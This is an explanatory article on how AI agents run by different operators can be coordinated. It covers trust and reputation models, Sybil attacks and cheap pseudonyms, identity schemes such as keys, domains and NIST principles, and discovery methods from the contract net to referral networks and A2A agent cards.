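# Coordinating autonomous AI agents through peer networks and reputation

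## Coordinating agents that have no common owner

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps without a person approving each one. If someone wants to travel to Lisbon, an ordinary chatbot lists flights, while an agent searches for flights, compares them, books one and pays for it. Most agents now combine a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text) with software that lets the model use a browser, an email account or a payment service. The operator of an agent is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. A multi-agent system is any set of agents that affect one another's work by exchanging messages, dividing a job or competing for one.

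AI agents increasingly deal with agents run by other operators. For example, a company's purchasing agent buys from a supplier's sales agent, or a personal assistant sends a document to a translation agent. Neither operator controls the other's software, and the two may have no history together. Designers have mostly turned to three methods that people use with strangers: connections to others who know the stranger, reputation, and the freedom to choose a partner and drop a bad one. How far these methods can govern software is an open question, because they developed among people, who cannot easily change their names and cannot copy themselves.

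### One owner and many

A firm that owns ten warehouse robots can coordinate them with a central scheduler, a program that lists the jobs and the robots and matches them. Ten jobs can be assigned to ten robots in more than 3.6 million ways, but standard methods find the best match quickly because all the information they need is in one place. The firm knows what each robot can lift, and no robot gains anything by overstating its strength. If two jobs clash, the firm decides which matters more.

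Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, write that agents with different owners in an open network cannot count on sharing an audit trail, a reputation system, incentives, a way to settle payments, rules on who may authorise what, or a body that vouches for identities. They add that one agent's output may become another's instruction, evidence or ground for payment, so an error in one firm's system can spread through several others before anybody notices.

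Operators can build some of this common ground. Zhu and colleagues favour recording identities, permissions and completed tasks on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party can quietly rewrite. They concede that a ledger cannot establish whether an agent's reasoning was correct. For example, it can prove when a translation arrived, but not whether the translation was good.

### Trust and reputation

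Peers are agents in the same network with no built-in authority over one another. In software, trust is one agent's estimate of how likely a peer is to perform a particular kind of task, which it uses to decide whether to rely on that peer. For example, an assistant may estimate that a translation agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting a French contract right and a 60 per cent chance with a Japanese one, while a second assistant with different experience has different estimates for both.

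Jøsang (2009), in slides for a conference on trust management, described the trusting party as dependent and the trusted party as holding power over the outcome. Their aims also differ, since the trusting party wants to assess the other's reliability and the trusted party wants to present its own in a good light.

An agent's reputation is a summary of its past conduct, drawn from a community's pooled records. As Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) described it, a reputation system usually lets parties rate each other after a transaction and combines the ratings into a score, which others consult before dealing with the same agent. They noted that the score also gives people a reason to behave well, because bad work can lose them future business.

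Trust is different from reputation, which is one kind of evidence an agent can use to decide how much to trust another. An assistant can rightly refuse to use an agent with an excellent reputation because that agent botched a job for it last week. It can also rely on an agent with no reputation because the assistant's own operator built and tested that agent. Even an accurate reputation can lead to misplaced trust, as when a buyer gives an agent a patent application because it has a thousand good ratings for restaurant menus.

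### A network of peers

A network is a set of things, called nodes, with links between them. In the network below, the nodes are five agents, and a link between two agents means they have worked together at least once.

```
      B
    /   \
  A       D --- E
    \   /
      C
```

The degree of a node is the number of its links. A has degree 2, D has degree 3 and E has degree 1. A path is a chain of links from one node to another. The shortest paths from A to E run through B and D or through C and D, and each is three links long. Only D has worked with E, so only D has first-hand evidence about E. If A listens only to its own past partners, that evidence must reach it through B or C. If D lies or leaves the network, A has no other evidence about E.

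A link between two agents can mean that they can exchange messages, that they have dealt with each other before, or that one trusts the other. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), an early design for dividing work among programs, assumed that every node could send a message to every other. Such a network of n nodes has n(n−1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 210 for an assistant and 20 translation agents. Agents on the internet are close to this, since almost any of them can reach almost any other. Far fewer pairs have dealt with each other before. Reputation is supposed to help an agent judge the peers it can reach but has no evidence about. Trust links also have a direction, because A may rely on B without B relying on A, so diagrams usually show them as arrows.

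### What earlier systems borrowed from people

Smith, who worked at a Canadian defence research establishment, studied how a processor with a task finds an idle processor suited to it, which he called the connection problem. He borrowed his solution from commerce. Nodes with tasks announced them, others bid, and the winner became a contractor that could subcontract parts of the job. Davis and Smith (1981) made the commercial analogy explicit in their title, *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*.

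Smith demonstrated the contract net on a simulated network of sensors and processors that mapped vehicle traffic. Processors looked for a good spread of sensors over their area, and sensors looked for the nearest processor. Choice of partner was thus part of the field from early on, as was control without a central scheduler. But the network still had a common owner. All the nodes served one purpose, so their interests did not conflict, and the program made bids binding. A contractor failed only by breaking down, and the task's manager then announced the task again. Smith was concerned with idle processors and clogged channels, and did not discuss false bids.

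A self-interested bidder, however, has reason to bid on everything and carry out only the jobs that pay best. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the protocol with a price for backing out. This price deals with broken commitments but doesn't help a buyer identify which bidders do good work.

Marsh (1994) came closer to that subject in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling. Marsh observed that research on groups of agents assumed they were trustworthy, and he expected this assumption to fail as soon as agents left the laboratory. His opening example is a driver whose car has broken down on a motorway. If a man in garage overalls arrives in a pick-up truck, the driver will probably accept his help, but if the man wears jeans and drives an old Volkswagen Beetle, the driver will ask a lot of questions first. Marsh wanted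 agents to make that kind of judgement, and he drew on the psychologist Morton Deutsch and the social theorists Niklas Luhmann and Diego Gambetta to describe what it involves.

Marsh represented trust as a number from −1 to just under +1. Each agent has a basic disposition to trust, a general level of trust in each agent it knows, and a level of trust in that agent in a given situation. Zero can mean that the other agent is unknown or that the evidence balances out. An agent normally needs some acquaintance with another to distrust it completely, at −1. Marsh excluded +1 because he held that trust involves weighing something up, which blind trust does not. He described his values as subjective probabilities, but probabilities can't be negative, so the lower half of the scale needs another interpretation. His idea of a threshold has fewer problems. An agent relies on another once its trust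 passes a certain level, which varies with the circumstances.

Around 2000, file-sharing services such as Napster and Gnutella connected large numbers of home computers directly. Users had little way to tell whether a file on an unknown machine matched its label, and many downloaded files without offering anything in return. Designers responded by having machines collect ratings from one another, much like word of mouth. Research on agents moved in the same direction. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, noted that agents with many different owners keep joining and leaving open systems, and that existing trust models performed worse as conditions changed. They proposed combining several sources of information. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in their review *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent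 systems*, described trust and reputation mechanisms as a key element in the design of multi-agent systems.

In 2011, Luigi Atzori, Antonio Iera and Giacomo Morabito proposed the Social Internet of Things, which applies the ideas of acquaintance and kinship to connected devices. Each device would record its relations with other devices, such as those from the same maker, in the same place or with the same owner, and use those relations to look for services. The analogy is loose. Two devices from the same production batch count as kin, but they may share a defect, so neither is a good independent source of information about the other.

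Language-model agents became popular in 2023 with AutoGPT, a program that planned tasks and browsed the web on its own. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) compares them with an earlier attempt to make agents work together. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body founded in 1996, gave agents a formal common language, but in trials even agents that followed the standard needed side agreements before they could work together. Language models remove much of this obstacle because they can interpret descriptions in ordinary prose. Two later protocols are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (November 2024), which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (April 2025), which lets agents from different makers discover and message one another. Agents now also have their own discussion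 site, Moltbook.

The new agents coordinate by talking to each other, and they take on roles borrowed from the office. Zhu and colleagues describe systems that assign roles such as planner and reviewer, and others that copy a software firm, with agents acting as product managers, programmers and testers. Giving an agent a role does not make it more competent, and if the planner misunderstands the task, the other agents may build on its mistake.

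Plain language also makes false advertising easy. According to *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), finding a suitable agent gets harder when agents describe their functions in natural language and change them over time, and malicious agents can advertise capabilities they lack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, adds that persuasion or a cleverly framed offer may sway a language model in a negotiation. It also claims that dealings between agents raise problems with no direct parallel in systems that people operate. This seems too strong, since people also fall for persuasion and forged documents. The differences that matter are probably cost and speed, since an operator can produce a thousand agents in an afternoon, each with its own name and sales pitch.

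### Hiring one of twenty translators

Suppose an assistant agent needs a contract translated, and a search turns up 20 translation agents, apparently from 20 different operators. The assistant has dealt with none of them. A correct translation is worth 10 to it, in whatever unit its operator chooses. A faulty one is worth −40, because the operator discovers the mistake only after acting on the text. Hiring nobody is worth 0.

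Let p be the probability that the chosen agent does the job correctly. The expected value of hiring it is

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40,

which is zero when p = 0.8. Above that figure hiring pays on average, and below it the assistant does better to leave the job undone. An agent that is right nine times in ten brings an average gain of 5 per job; one that is right seven times in ten brings an average loss of 5. The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of gain and loss, 40/50, so it depends entirely on the stakes. If a correct job were worth 40 and a faulty one cost 10, the threshold would fall to 0.2 and almost any translator would do.

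Entering a contract with another agent fits Deutsch's account of a trusting choice, which Marsh took as a starting point. In such a choice, the outcome is uncertain and depends on somebody else, and a bad result hurts more than a good one helps. Other writers whom Marsh cites hold that the harm only sometimes outweighs the benefit, but it plausibly does for a contract.

Picking at random does badly even in a good market. Imagine that 15 of the 20 agents never make a mistake and the other five always do. A random choice then succeeds with probability 0.75, and the assistant loses 2.5 per job on average. If it could tell the 15 from the five, it would gain 10 every time. Reliable information about the agents is therefore worth up to 10 per job to the assistant, which would otherwise do best to hire nobody. Getting that information, and acting on it safely, takes eight steps:

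1. Identify each agent, so that a record made today still refers to the same agent next month, and so that 20 names do not turn out to be one operator in disguise (a Sybil attack).
2. Find the agents that can do the job at all, among the many that offer something similar.
3. Score each candidate from its past work, with some allowance for how little work there may be to go on.
4. Use what other agents report about the candidates, knowing that some reports will be mistaken and others dishonest.
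5. Choose a partner in a way that makes good work pay for the translation agents as well.
6. Test the whole arrangement against operators who set out to manipulate it.
7. Authorise the chosen agent to do only as much as its record supports. A good history with menus is thin ground for giving it access to a client's files.
8. Describe the resulting network to the people who oversee it, without crediting software with friendships, grudges or a sense of shame.

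## Giving each agent an identity that lasts

Suppose one of the 20 translation agents, named LinguaBot, ruins a contract in March. The assistant makes a note of it, which will protect the assistant in April only if the name still belongs to the same agent and that agent has not come back under another name. Researchers call coming back under a new name "whitewashing".

Reputation serves two purposes that need different kinds of identity. To predict how an agent will behave, it should be tied to the model, prompt and tools that do the work. Reputation is also an incentive to behave well, and for that it should be tied to the operator, who keeps the profit. An agent can keep the same name when its operator or any of these components changes.

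### What a record can attach to

The cheapest option is a cryptographic key. The operator generates a pair of very long numbers, keeps one private and publishes the other. The private key produces signatures that anyone can check with the public key but nobody can forge. If the same key signs LinguaBot's bids in March and in April, the buyer knows that a holder of that key made both. The buyer does not learn who that is, how many other keys they have, or whether they have given someone a copy. sphelps explains in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies* that other parties can add signed credentials to the identifier, such as one confirming which company built the agent. Such a credential is only as reliable as whoever issued it.

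A web domain ties the agent to an address that people may already know. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), or AGTP-TRUST, proposes a check in which the operator proves control of a domain by adding an entry to its public records. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard. The check shows who controlled the domain on the day it was carried out, but domains expire and change hands. AGTP-TRUST leaves it to a later version to specify what should happen when a verified agent's operator loses the domain.

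Registering the operator gives a buyer somebody to complain to or sue, and the registration stays valid when the keys change. It doesn't show how well a particular agent works, since one company can run both good and bad agents.

A record can also attach to the software. *ERC-8259*, a draft proposal for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, includes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if the model's file changes. But the same model can behave very differently with a different prompt or tools, so the fingerprint would have to cover those too. A remote buyer also sees only the agent's replies, which don't show whether the registered model wrote them.

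### A new model or owner behind the same name

If LinguaBot earns a thousand good ratings with an expensive model and its operator then switches to a cheap one, the key, the domain and the registered company stay the same, but the ratings describe software that no longer runs. Such a change need not be dishonest. The new model may be better, or the supplier may have updated the old one without asking the operator.

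In the forum discussion of *ERC-8259*, one participant suggested that the simplest rule would be to forbid upgrades and make every new model start with no reputation. The proposal's author outlined two alternatives: each upgrade could link to the previous version and inherit part of its reputation, or only a major change could create a new identity. Starting with no reputation protects buyers from an outdated record, but it also means that an operator who fixes a fault loses the reputation they had earned. Full inheritance lets an operator build a reputation with good software and keep it after switching to bad software.

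Keeping two records would probably work better. The operator's history would carry over, and each rating would also name the version that did the job. A buyer could then see that the operator has behaved well for three years and that the current version has completed 12 jobs. This still relies on operators to declare version changes. An undeclared change would show up only in the quality of the work.

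Names can also be sold. According to a column in the Press Herald, traders buy and sell established social media accounts, and a verified one from 2009 sold for about $900. An agent's key is even easier to sell, because the buyer only needs a copy of it. Some blockchain projects use tokens that cannot move between accounts, but the owner can still hand over the key to the whole account. A sale isn't always harmful. An operator about to leave the market has little reason to keep behaving well, but the chance to sell a good name can provide one, as the economist Steven Tadelis showed in 2000.

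### Twenty names, one operator

Even with lasting names, the assistant cannot tell whether its 20 translators belong to 20 different operators. It might give three of them the same clause and compare the results, but that check is worthless if one program produced all three translations. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that in a large network nobody can rule this out without an authority that vouches for identities.

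Douceur assumed a network kinder than any real one, in which every message arrives and encryption always works. Each member knows strangers only through their messages. Two names can then prove that they are separate only by doing something that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- A party with 20 times the resources of the weakest member can pass as 20 members, because any test the weakest can pass, it can pass 20 times over.
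- If the tests take place at different times, one party can pass as any number of members by taking them one after another.
- If members can vouch for new ones, and five vouchers are enough, then five dishonest members can admit as many invented ones as they like.
- If honest members do not test at the same time, even a weak attacker can show a different name to each group of vouchers. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it gets 20 names.

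If each faulty party has 20 names, a system designed to tolerate faults in a third of its names can tolerate only one faulty party in 60. Preventing this without an authority would require all members to have nearly equal resources and to test every name at the same moment. A name would also need more members to vouch for it than there are faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic. They look no more realistic for agents, whose operators can rent computing power by the hour.

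The argument shows only that an attack is possible. It may not be profitable, since running 20 convincing translators takes resources. The argument also doesn't apply to systems that have an authority, and many have one without advertising it. Systems that identify members by domain name, for instance, depend on ICANN, the body that oversees domain names. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers, found no general solution. Some designs accept that false names will get in and use the network's links to limit their influence.

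### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

Suppose a translator makes a profit of 2 on each honest job, and each future job counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, because the business may close or because its owner prefers money sooner. This 0.9 is the discount factor. If an operator caught cheating loses all later business, a lasting name is worth

0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + 0.9³ × 2 + … = (0.9 × 2) / 0.1 = 18.

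Even a permanent name deters cheating only when the operator would gain less than 18 from it. An operator who could gain an extra 10 by delivering a careless translation does better to stay honest, but one who could gain 25 will cheat anyway.

If new names are free, a cheat can switch names without losing anything, so reputation is no deterrent. If buyers are wary of newcomers and a new name costs its holder 5 in lost early business, the deterrent is 5. The careless translation is then profitable, and it is profitable again under each new name. These figures assume that buyers always catch a cheat. If they catch only half, the deterrent falls to 9 for a lasting name and 2.5 for a replaceable one.

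Buyers could restore the full deterrent by treating newcomers so badly that a new name costs 18, but this would also take everything an honest newcomer could expect to earn.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a better convention could avoid this loss. In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the history of every name. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

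With permanent names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the last round, and cooperation is almost complete. This fails when players can get new names for free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate with them again. Players could threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single offence by anyone, but then one mistake or one malicious player would ruin the whole market.

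In the convention that survives, newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them part of the time. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must cheat about 58 per cent of the newcomers they meet to make changing names unattractive. The average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. In this example it is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

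Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable convention does noticeably better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers, or they would cheat and rename themselves. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Honest newcomers lose value too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

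The loss rises from 5 per cent to 11 per cent if a fifth of the players leave each round, and the proof does not cover turnover of 30 per cent or more. Turnover would be well above that limit among agents that operators create for one task and then delete. The model also assumes that players are matched at random and that records are accurate. In real markets, the dues can be milder than outright cheating. On eBay, for example, a new buyer might have to wait for a cheque to clear, and a new seller might have to accept a lower price.

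This result complicates an argument made in the discussion of *ERC-8259* by a representative of Agent Health Monitor, which scores about 20,000 agent accounts from registries including ERC-8004. The representative argued that limited evidence about an agent is not evidence against it. That is right when predicting how an agent will behave, but if buyers treat unknown agents as well as proven ones, an agent again loses nothing by changing its name.

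### Fees, deposits and one name per operator

An entry fee for each name makes the dues explicit. No one has to judge whether an agent cheated, because anyone who takes a new name pays again. With a deposit, the operator gets the money back on leaving unless the operator has cheated. The table applies both to the example above, leaving aside the cost of having the deposit tied up.

| Arrangement | Cheating deterred if it gains less than | What an honest newcomer can expect to earn |
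|---|---|---|
| Free names, newcomers treated like anyone else | 0 | 18 |
| New name costs 5 in lost business | 5 | 13 |
| The same, plus an entry fee of 13 | 18 | 0 |
| The same, plus a refundable deposit of 13 | 18 | 13 |
| One permanent name per operator | 18 | 18 |

Fees also work poorly when some operators are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick considered players who value money a hundred times less than the poorest do. With the payoffs in their model, only a fee above 100 would deter these rich players, but a fee that high would keep out poor players, who can expect to earn about 10 in total.

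Deposits are easier on honest newcomers, but somebody has to decide whether a translation was bad enough for the operator to lose the deposit. A false complaint can then cost an honest operator money.

Another remedy is to require proof that a human stands behind each agent. sphelps describes several such schemes. World ID scans a person's iris, BrightID checks who knows whom, and Proof of Humanity requires a video and an existing member who will vouch for the applicant. The platform PipeIQ already attaches such proof to agents. But one person can stand behind a thousand agents unless the scheme limits the number, and people can lend or sell their credentials.

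The last row of the table needs a system that gives each operator only one name. Friedman and Resnick designed one that also keeps the operator's real identity secret, and they explained it with envelopes. The operator writes a pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, signs the outside and sends it to an intermediary. The intermediary checks that this operator has never had a pseudonym for this market, then signs the unopened envelope and returns it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet, so the operator has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify a key in the same way, without seeing it. The intermediary could still guess which name belongs to the operator if it appeared in the market right after the request, so a careful operator would wait before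 using it.

Other players can then cooperate only with those who have certified names, which makes the dues unnecessary. The drawback is that everybody must rely on the intermediary, which is the kind of authority Douceur argued was needed. The design also suits people better than companies, because setting up a new company is much easier than changing an iris.

### Trust tiers

AGTP-TRUST sorts agents into three tiers with different requirements for proof. Tier 1 agents have passed a check of their domain, their entry in a public log, or both their domain and a blockchain address. Tier 2 agents only claim to belong to an organisation, and without a further certificate they may do little more than look things up. Tier 3 is for experiments.

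Each agent also has a trust score from 0 to 1 that reflects its conduct. Hood keeps this score separate from the tier, so a Tier 1 agent that has behaved badly may score 0.30, while a Tier 2 agent with a good history scores 0.85. This is useful because knowing who runs an agent is different from knowing whether it does good work.

The tiers do less to stop operators from escaping a bad reputation by registering new agents. They do not limit how many agents an operator may register, and a cheat can buy several domains. Hood recommends that new agents start with a score between 0.40 and 0.60, so an operator whose agent has fallen to 0.30 could get a better score by registering a new one. Whether that is worthwhile would depend on the cost of registration and on how buyers treat agents in the middle of the scale, which the draft lets buyers decide.

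### Privacy and accountability

Requiring every operator to register under a real name would make whitewashing much harder, but some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick gave the example of online support groups for people with AIDS. An assistant that asks medical questions for its owner raises the same concern. sphelps adds that naming the person behind an agent can expose that person to manipulation and strict checks can shut out legitimate newcomers who lack the right credentials.

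Ford and Strauss argued that the problem is disposable names, not anonymity. They proposed "pseudonym parties", gatherings at which each person who attends receives one online persona. This lets a market exclude a cheat permanently, but it doesn't tell a victim whom to sue. That may be enough for the translation of a restaurant menu, but a buyer who would lose 40 from a faulty contract translation has good reason to insist on a named operator. It also makes sense to require more identification from sellers than from buyers, because a business selling translations has a weaker claim to anonymity than a private person whose assistant buys one.

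### Official work on agent identity

Government work on agent identity is at an early stage and has begun with agents inside organisations. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made research on agent security and identity one of three priorities of a new standards initiative, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) requested public comment on basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last or expire with the task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. The first project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as the assistant's 20 translators.

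NIST received more than 600 responses. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that the systems that manage agents' identity and access were still maturing. In August, NIST warned that people deploying agents were repeating mistakes that had troubled identity systems for decades.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and the agent should leave a record that it cannot alter. The principles cover both consumer and business uses.

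NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet the requirements for agent identity. It plans to build demonstrations and then publish a practical guide. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as planned.

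## Finding other agents

Even with lasting names for agents, the assistant still has to learn which of them translate contracts. It can search a central directory, hand the job to a broker, announce the job and wait for bids, send a query to every agent it can reach, or ask agents it already knows for a referral. These methods differ mainly in who has to know what each agent can do.

### Directories and brokers

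A directory is a list of agents and their abilities. LinguaBot's operator registers the agent's address and a description of its services. The assistant sends the directory a query, such as "contracts, Japanese to English", receives the matching entries and contacts the candidates itself. Entries usually expire unless the agent renews them, because otherwise the list would fill up with agents that no longer run. The FIPA standards described such a service, called a directory facilitator. A directory can search operators' descriptions or, as the system Cairn does, written reviews of past work.

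A broker also keeps a list, but it picks the provider and passes the job on. This is convenient for the assistant, which sends one request and gets a translation back, and the other 19 translators never see the client's contract. But the assistant may not learn which agent did the work. In that case it can't build up a record of that agent and can only judge the broker, which may favour the providers that pay it most.

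Either way, the assistant depends on one service. Running copies of the directory on several machines protects against a crash, but not against an owner who sells the top places or leaves out a competitor.

### Open calls for bids

The contract net, Smith's protocol from 1980, needs no list. The node with the task, called the manager, finds a contractor in four steps:

1. Announce: the manager sends out a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
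2. Bid: each node that meets the conditions ranks the task against others it has heard about. Once idle, it can bid on the most attractive one, describing its relevant abilities.
3. Award: the manager ranks the bids as they arrive. It can award the contract as soon as it receives a good enough bid, without waiting for the deadline.
4. Report: the contractor sends back the results, either all at once or in stages.

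Smith designed much of this to reduce the number of messages. For example, managers don't notify unsuccessful bidders, and a manager that already knows a suitable node can skip the bidding. If nobody bids, the manager can ask nodes to reply immediately if they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other work, then use the replies to decide whether to wait or relax its conditions. When most nodes are busy, idle nodes can instead advertise themselves to managers. The failure of a single node can't block the whole process.

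However, each node decides for itself whether it meets the conditions, so an open call to 20 unknown translators may produce 20 claims that the assistant still has to check. The rule that only idle nodes bid also spreads work less effectively among software agents, since an operator can start another copy of a busy one.

### Flooding

An announcement reaches everybody only if the sender can address everybody, but in many peer-to-peer networks each node knows only a few others. A query can then spread by flooding, in which the assistant sends it to all its neighbours and each of them forwards it to all of its own neighbours except the one it came from. Nodes drop queries they have already seen, and a counter limits how many steps a query can travel. Any node with a match replies. The early file-sharing network Gnutella searched for files this way.

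Flooding finds almost anything within range, but it is expensive. If each node has four links and the limit is seven steps, one query can cause

4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 + 972 + 2,916 = 4,372 messages,

even if the first neighbour had the answer. A lower limit saves messages but misses agents farther away.

### Short paths and how to find them

Agents could send fewer messages by passing the query to one acquaintance at a time, always choosing the one that seems closest to the answer. This works well only if short chains of acquaintances exist and agents can find them.

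People seem to manage both. In experiments in the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people in Nebraska to get a letter to a stranger in Massachusetts. They knew the stranger's address and occupation, but could send the letter only to somebody they knew on a first-name basis, who then had to follow the same rule. The successful chains averaged between five and six intermediate steps, according to *The Small-World Phenomenon* (Kleinberg, 2000).

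In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz proposed an explanation for such short chains. In a circle of 1,000 nodes, each linked to its 10 nearest neighbours, nodes that share a neighbour are often linked to each other, but the average path between two nodes is about 50 links long. If all the links were random, the average path would be only about three links long, but a node's neighbours would rarely be linked to each other. Watts and Strogatz found that replacing a small share of the local links with random ones makes paths almost as short as in a random network, while most local groups stay intact. They called such networks small worlds.

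But short paths help an agent only if it can find them. A computer with a map of every link can easily find the shortest path, but a node that has only a list of its own links cannot tell which linked node has a useful shortcut. If the shortcuts are random, a node's position does not indicate where its shortcut leads.

Kleinberg studied what kind of network would make short paths findable. His model is a square grid with n nodes on each side. In the simplest version, each node links to its four nearest neighbours and to one long-range contact. The probability that this contact is a particular node at distance d is proportional to 1/dʳ. When r is 0, all nodes are equally likely. The larger r is, the closer the contact tends to be. Each node that receives the message follows a greedy rule and passes it to the linked node nearest the target.

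When r is 2, the expected number of steps is at most a constant times (log n)². This is because the number of nodes between distance d and distance 2d grows with d², while the chance of a link to each of them falls with d². These effects cancel out, so a node's long-range contact is about equally likely to be 2 to 4, 4 to 8, or 8 to 16 steps away, and so on. There are about log n such ranges, so each node on the way has a chance of roughly 1 in log n of having a link that halves the remaining distance. Finding such a link takes about log n steps, and reaching the target takes about log n halvings.

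Kleinberg proved that at every other value of r, any method that uses only local information takes far longer on large grids. If r is below 2, the long-range links are too scattered to guide the message to the target. For example, when r is 0, the message has to get within about n^(2/3) of the target before it can walk the rest of the way quickly. A random link lands in that area with a probability of only about 1/n^(2/3), so finding one takes about n^(2/3) steps. If r is above 2, most links are too short to cover the distance.

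| Exponent r | Number of steps | Growth of this bound when n rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least a constant times n^(2/3) | 100 times |
| 1 | At least a constant times n^(1/3) | 10 times |
| 2 | At most a constant times (log n)² | 4 times |
| 3 | At least a constant times n^(1/2) | 32 times |

Even at the best exponent, a search that uses only local information visits more nodes than the shortest path requires. *Optimal Path Search in Small Worlds* (Giakkoupis and Schabanel, 2011) reports that the longest of the shortest paths in this network grows only with log n, but any method based on local information must visit at least about log² n nodes.

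For agents, distance has to mean something like difference in skills. An assistant looking for a Japanese contract translator should ask a French contract translator before a hotel-booking agent, because the French translator's skills are closer to the ones it needs. The search will be quick only if agents have acquaintances at every distance, with many in similar lines of work and a few in very different ones. Agents' links may not follow this pattern. Each node in Kleinberg's model also has accurate locations for its contacts, whereas agents describe their own skills and may lie about them.

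### Referral networks

In a referral network, an agent that can't help replies with the names of others, and the asker decides whom to contact next. *Self-Organizing Referral Networks* (Yolum and Singh, 2003) describes a referral as a link that one agent makes for another on demand. In *Engineering Self-Organizing Referral Networks for Trustworthy Service Selection* (Yolum and Singh, 2005), an agent that receives a request may provide the service or refer the asker elsewhere, and the asker then judges the result, possibly with its user's help. Because the asker sees who recommended whom, it can hold a bad recommendation against the agent that made it.

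Yu and Singh (2002), in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, used referrals to find witnesses who had dealt with a particular agent. The asker first contacts its neighbours, a small group chosen from its acquaintances. A neighbour that has dealt with the agent describes its experience, and one that hasn't may suggest others to ask. A chain of referrals ends when it produces an answer, grows to six links, or reaches an agent that can neither answer nor refer. The asker never follows two referrals to the same agent. Each agent keeps separate estimates of its acquaintances' expertise (how well they do their work) and sociability (how good their referrals are), since an agent that translates badly may still know an excellent translator.

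Yu and Singh tested the model in simulations in which each agent kept up to 12 acquaintances, four of them as neighbours. From time to time, agents replaced neighbours with acquaintances whose expertise better matched their needs, which changed the structure of the network. In one run, an agent earned a high reputation and then started answering only a quarter of the queries it could answer. The other agents gradually dropped it until it was no longer anyone's neighbour.

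By then, however, its reputation was 0, the same as a newcomer's. Yu and Singh suggested that agents could keep blacklists to tell such an agent from a newcomer. They also compared communities of 20 and 100 agents. The reputation of an agent that stopped cooperating stayed around −0.5 in the small community but returned to 0 in the large one. A cheat in a large network may therefore not need a new name to shed its bad reputation. The model relies on honest agents outnumbering malicious ones, and Yu and Singh left lying and rumours for later work.

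### Links in the Social Internet of Things

Referral networks build links from experience. The Social Internet of Things, the scheme by Atzori, Iera and Morabito that treats connected devices as acquaintances, creates them from facts about the devices. It has five types of link:

- Parental links connect devices from the same manufacturer and production period.
- Co-location links connect devices that are in the same place.
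- Co-work links connect devices that work together on an application.
- Ownership links connect devices with the same owner.
- Social links connect devices that meet because their owners do.

Knowing the type of link helps a device decide which others to ask. A printer with a faulty setting might ask printers from the same batch, while a thermostat that needs the outdoor temperature would ask a device nearby. Most of these links have rough equivalents among software agents, which may share a base model, an operator or a past project, though physical location rarely matters. If the assistant needs a translator, agents it has worked with on other contracts are probably the best to ask. Agents with the same operator may be more willing to help, but they also have a reason to recommend one another. Agents with the same base model, like devices from the same batch, may share faults.

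### Agent cards, registries and naming services

Present practice relies mostly on self-description. An agent that follows Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) publishes an agent card, a file that other agents can find at a standard place on its web domain. A shortened card for LinguaBot might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "LinguaBot",
  "description": "Translates contracts from French to English",
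  "version": "3.1",
  "provider": { "organization": "Lingua Ltd" },
  "skills": [
    { "id": "contract-fr-en",
      "name": "Contract translation",
      "tags": ["legal", "French", "English"] }
  ]
}
```

A full card also gives the agent's address, the formats it accepts and how callers must identify themselves. The assistant reads the card, picks a skill and sends a request. If the assistant doesn't already know the agent's domain, it needs a registry, which collects such descriptions and lets agents search them.

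An agent card describes the agent's skills in ordinary language. The Semantic Web, a project that began in the early 2000s, tried to use formal labels to make information on websites readable by machines. Petrova and colleagues say its adoption was limited because vocabularies were hard to agree on and labelling took a lot of work. Agent cards avoid most of this work because a language model reads them.

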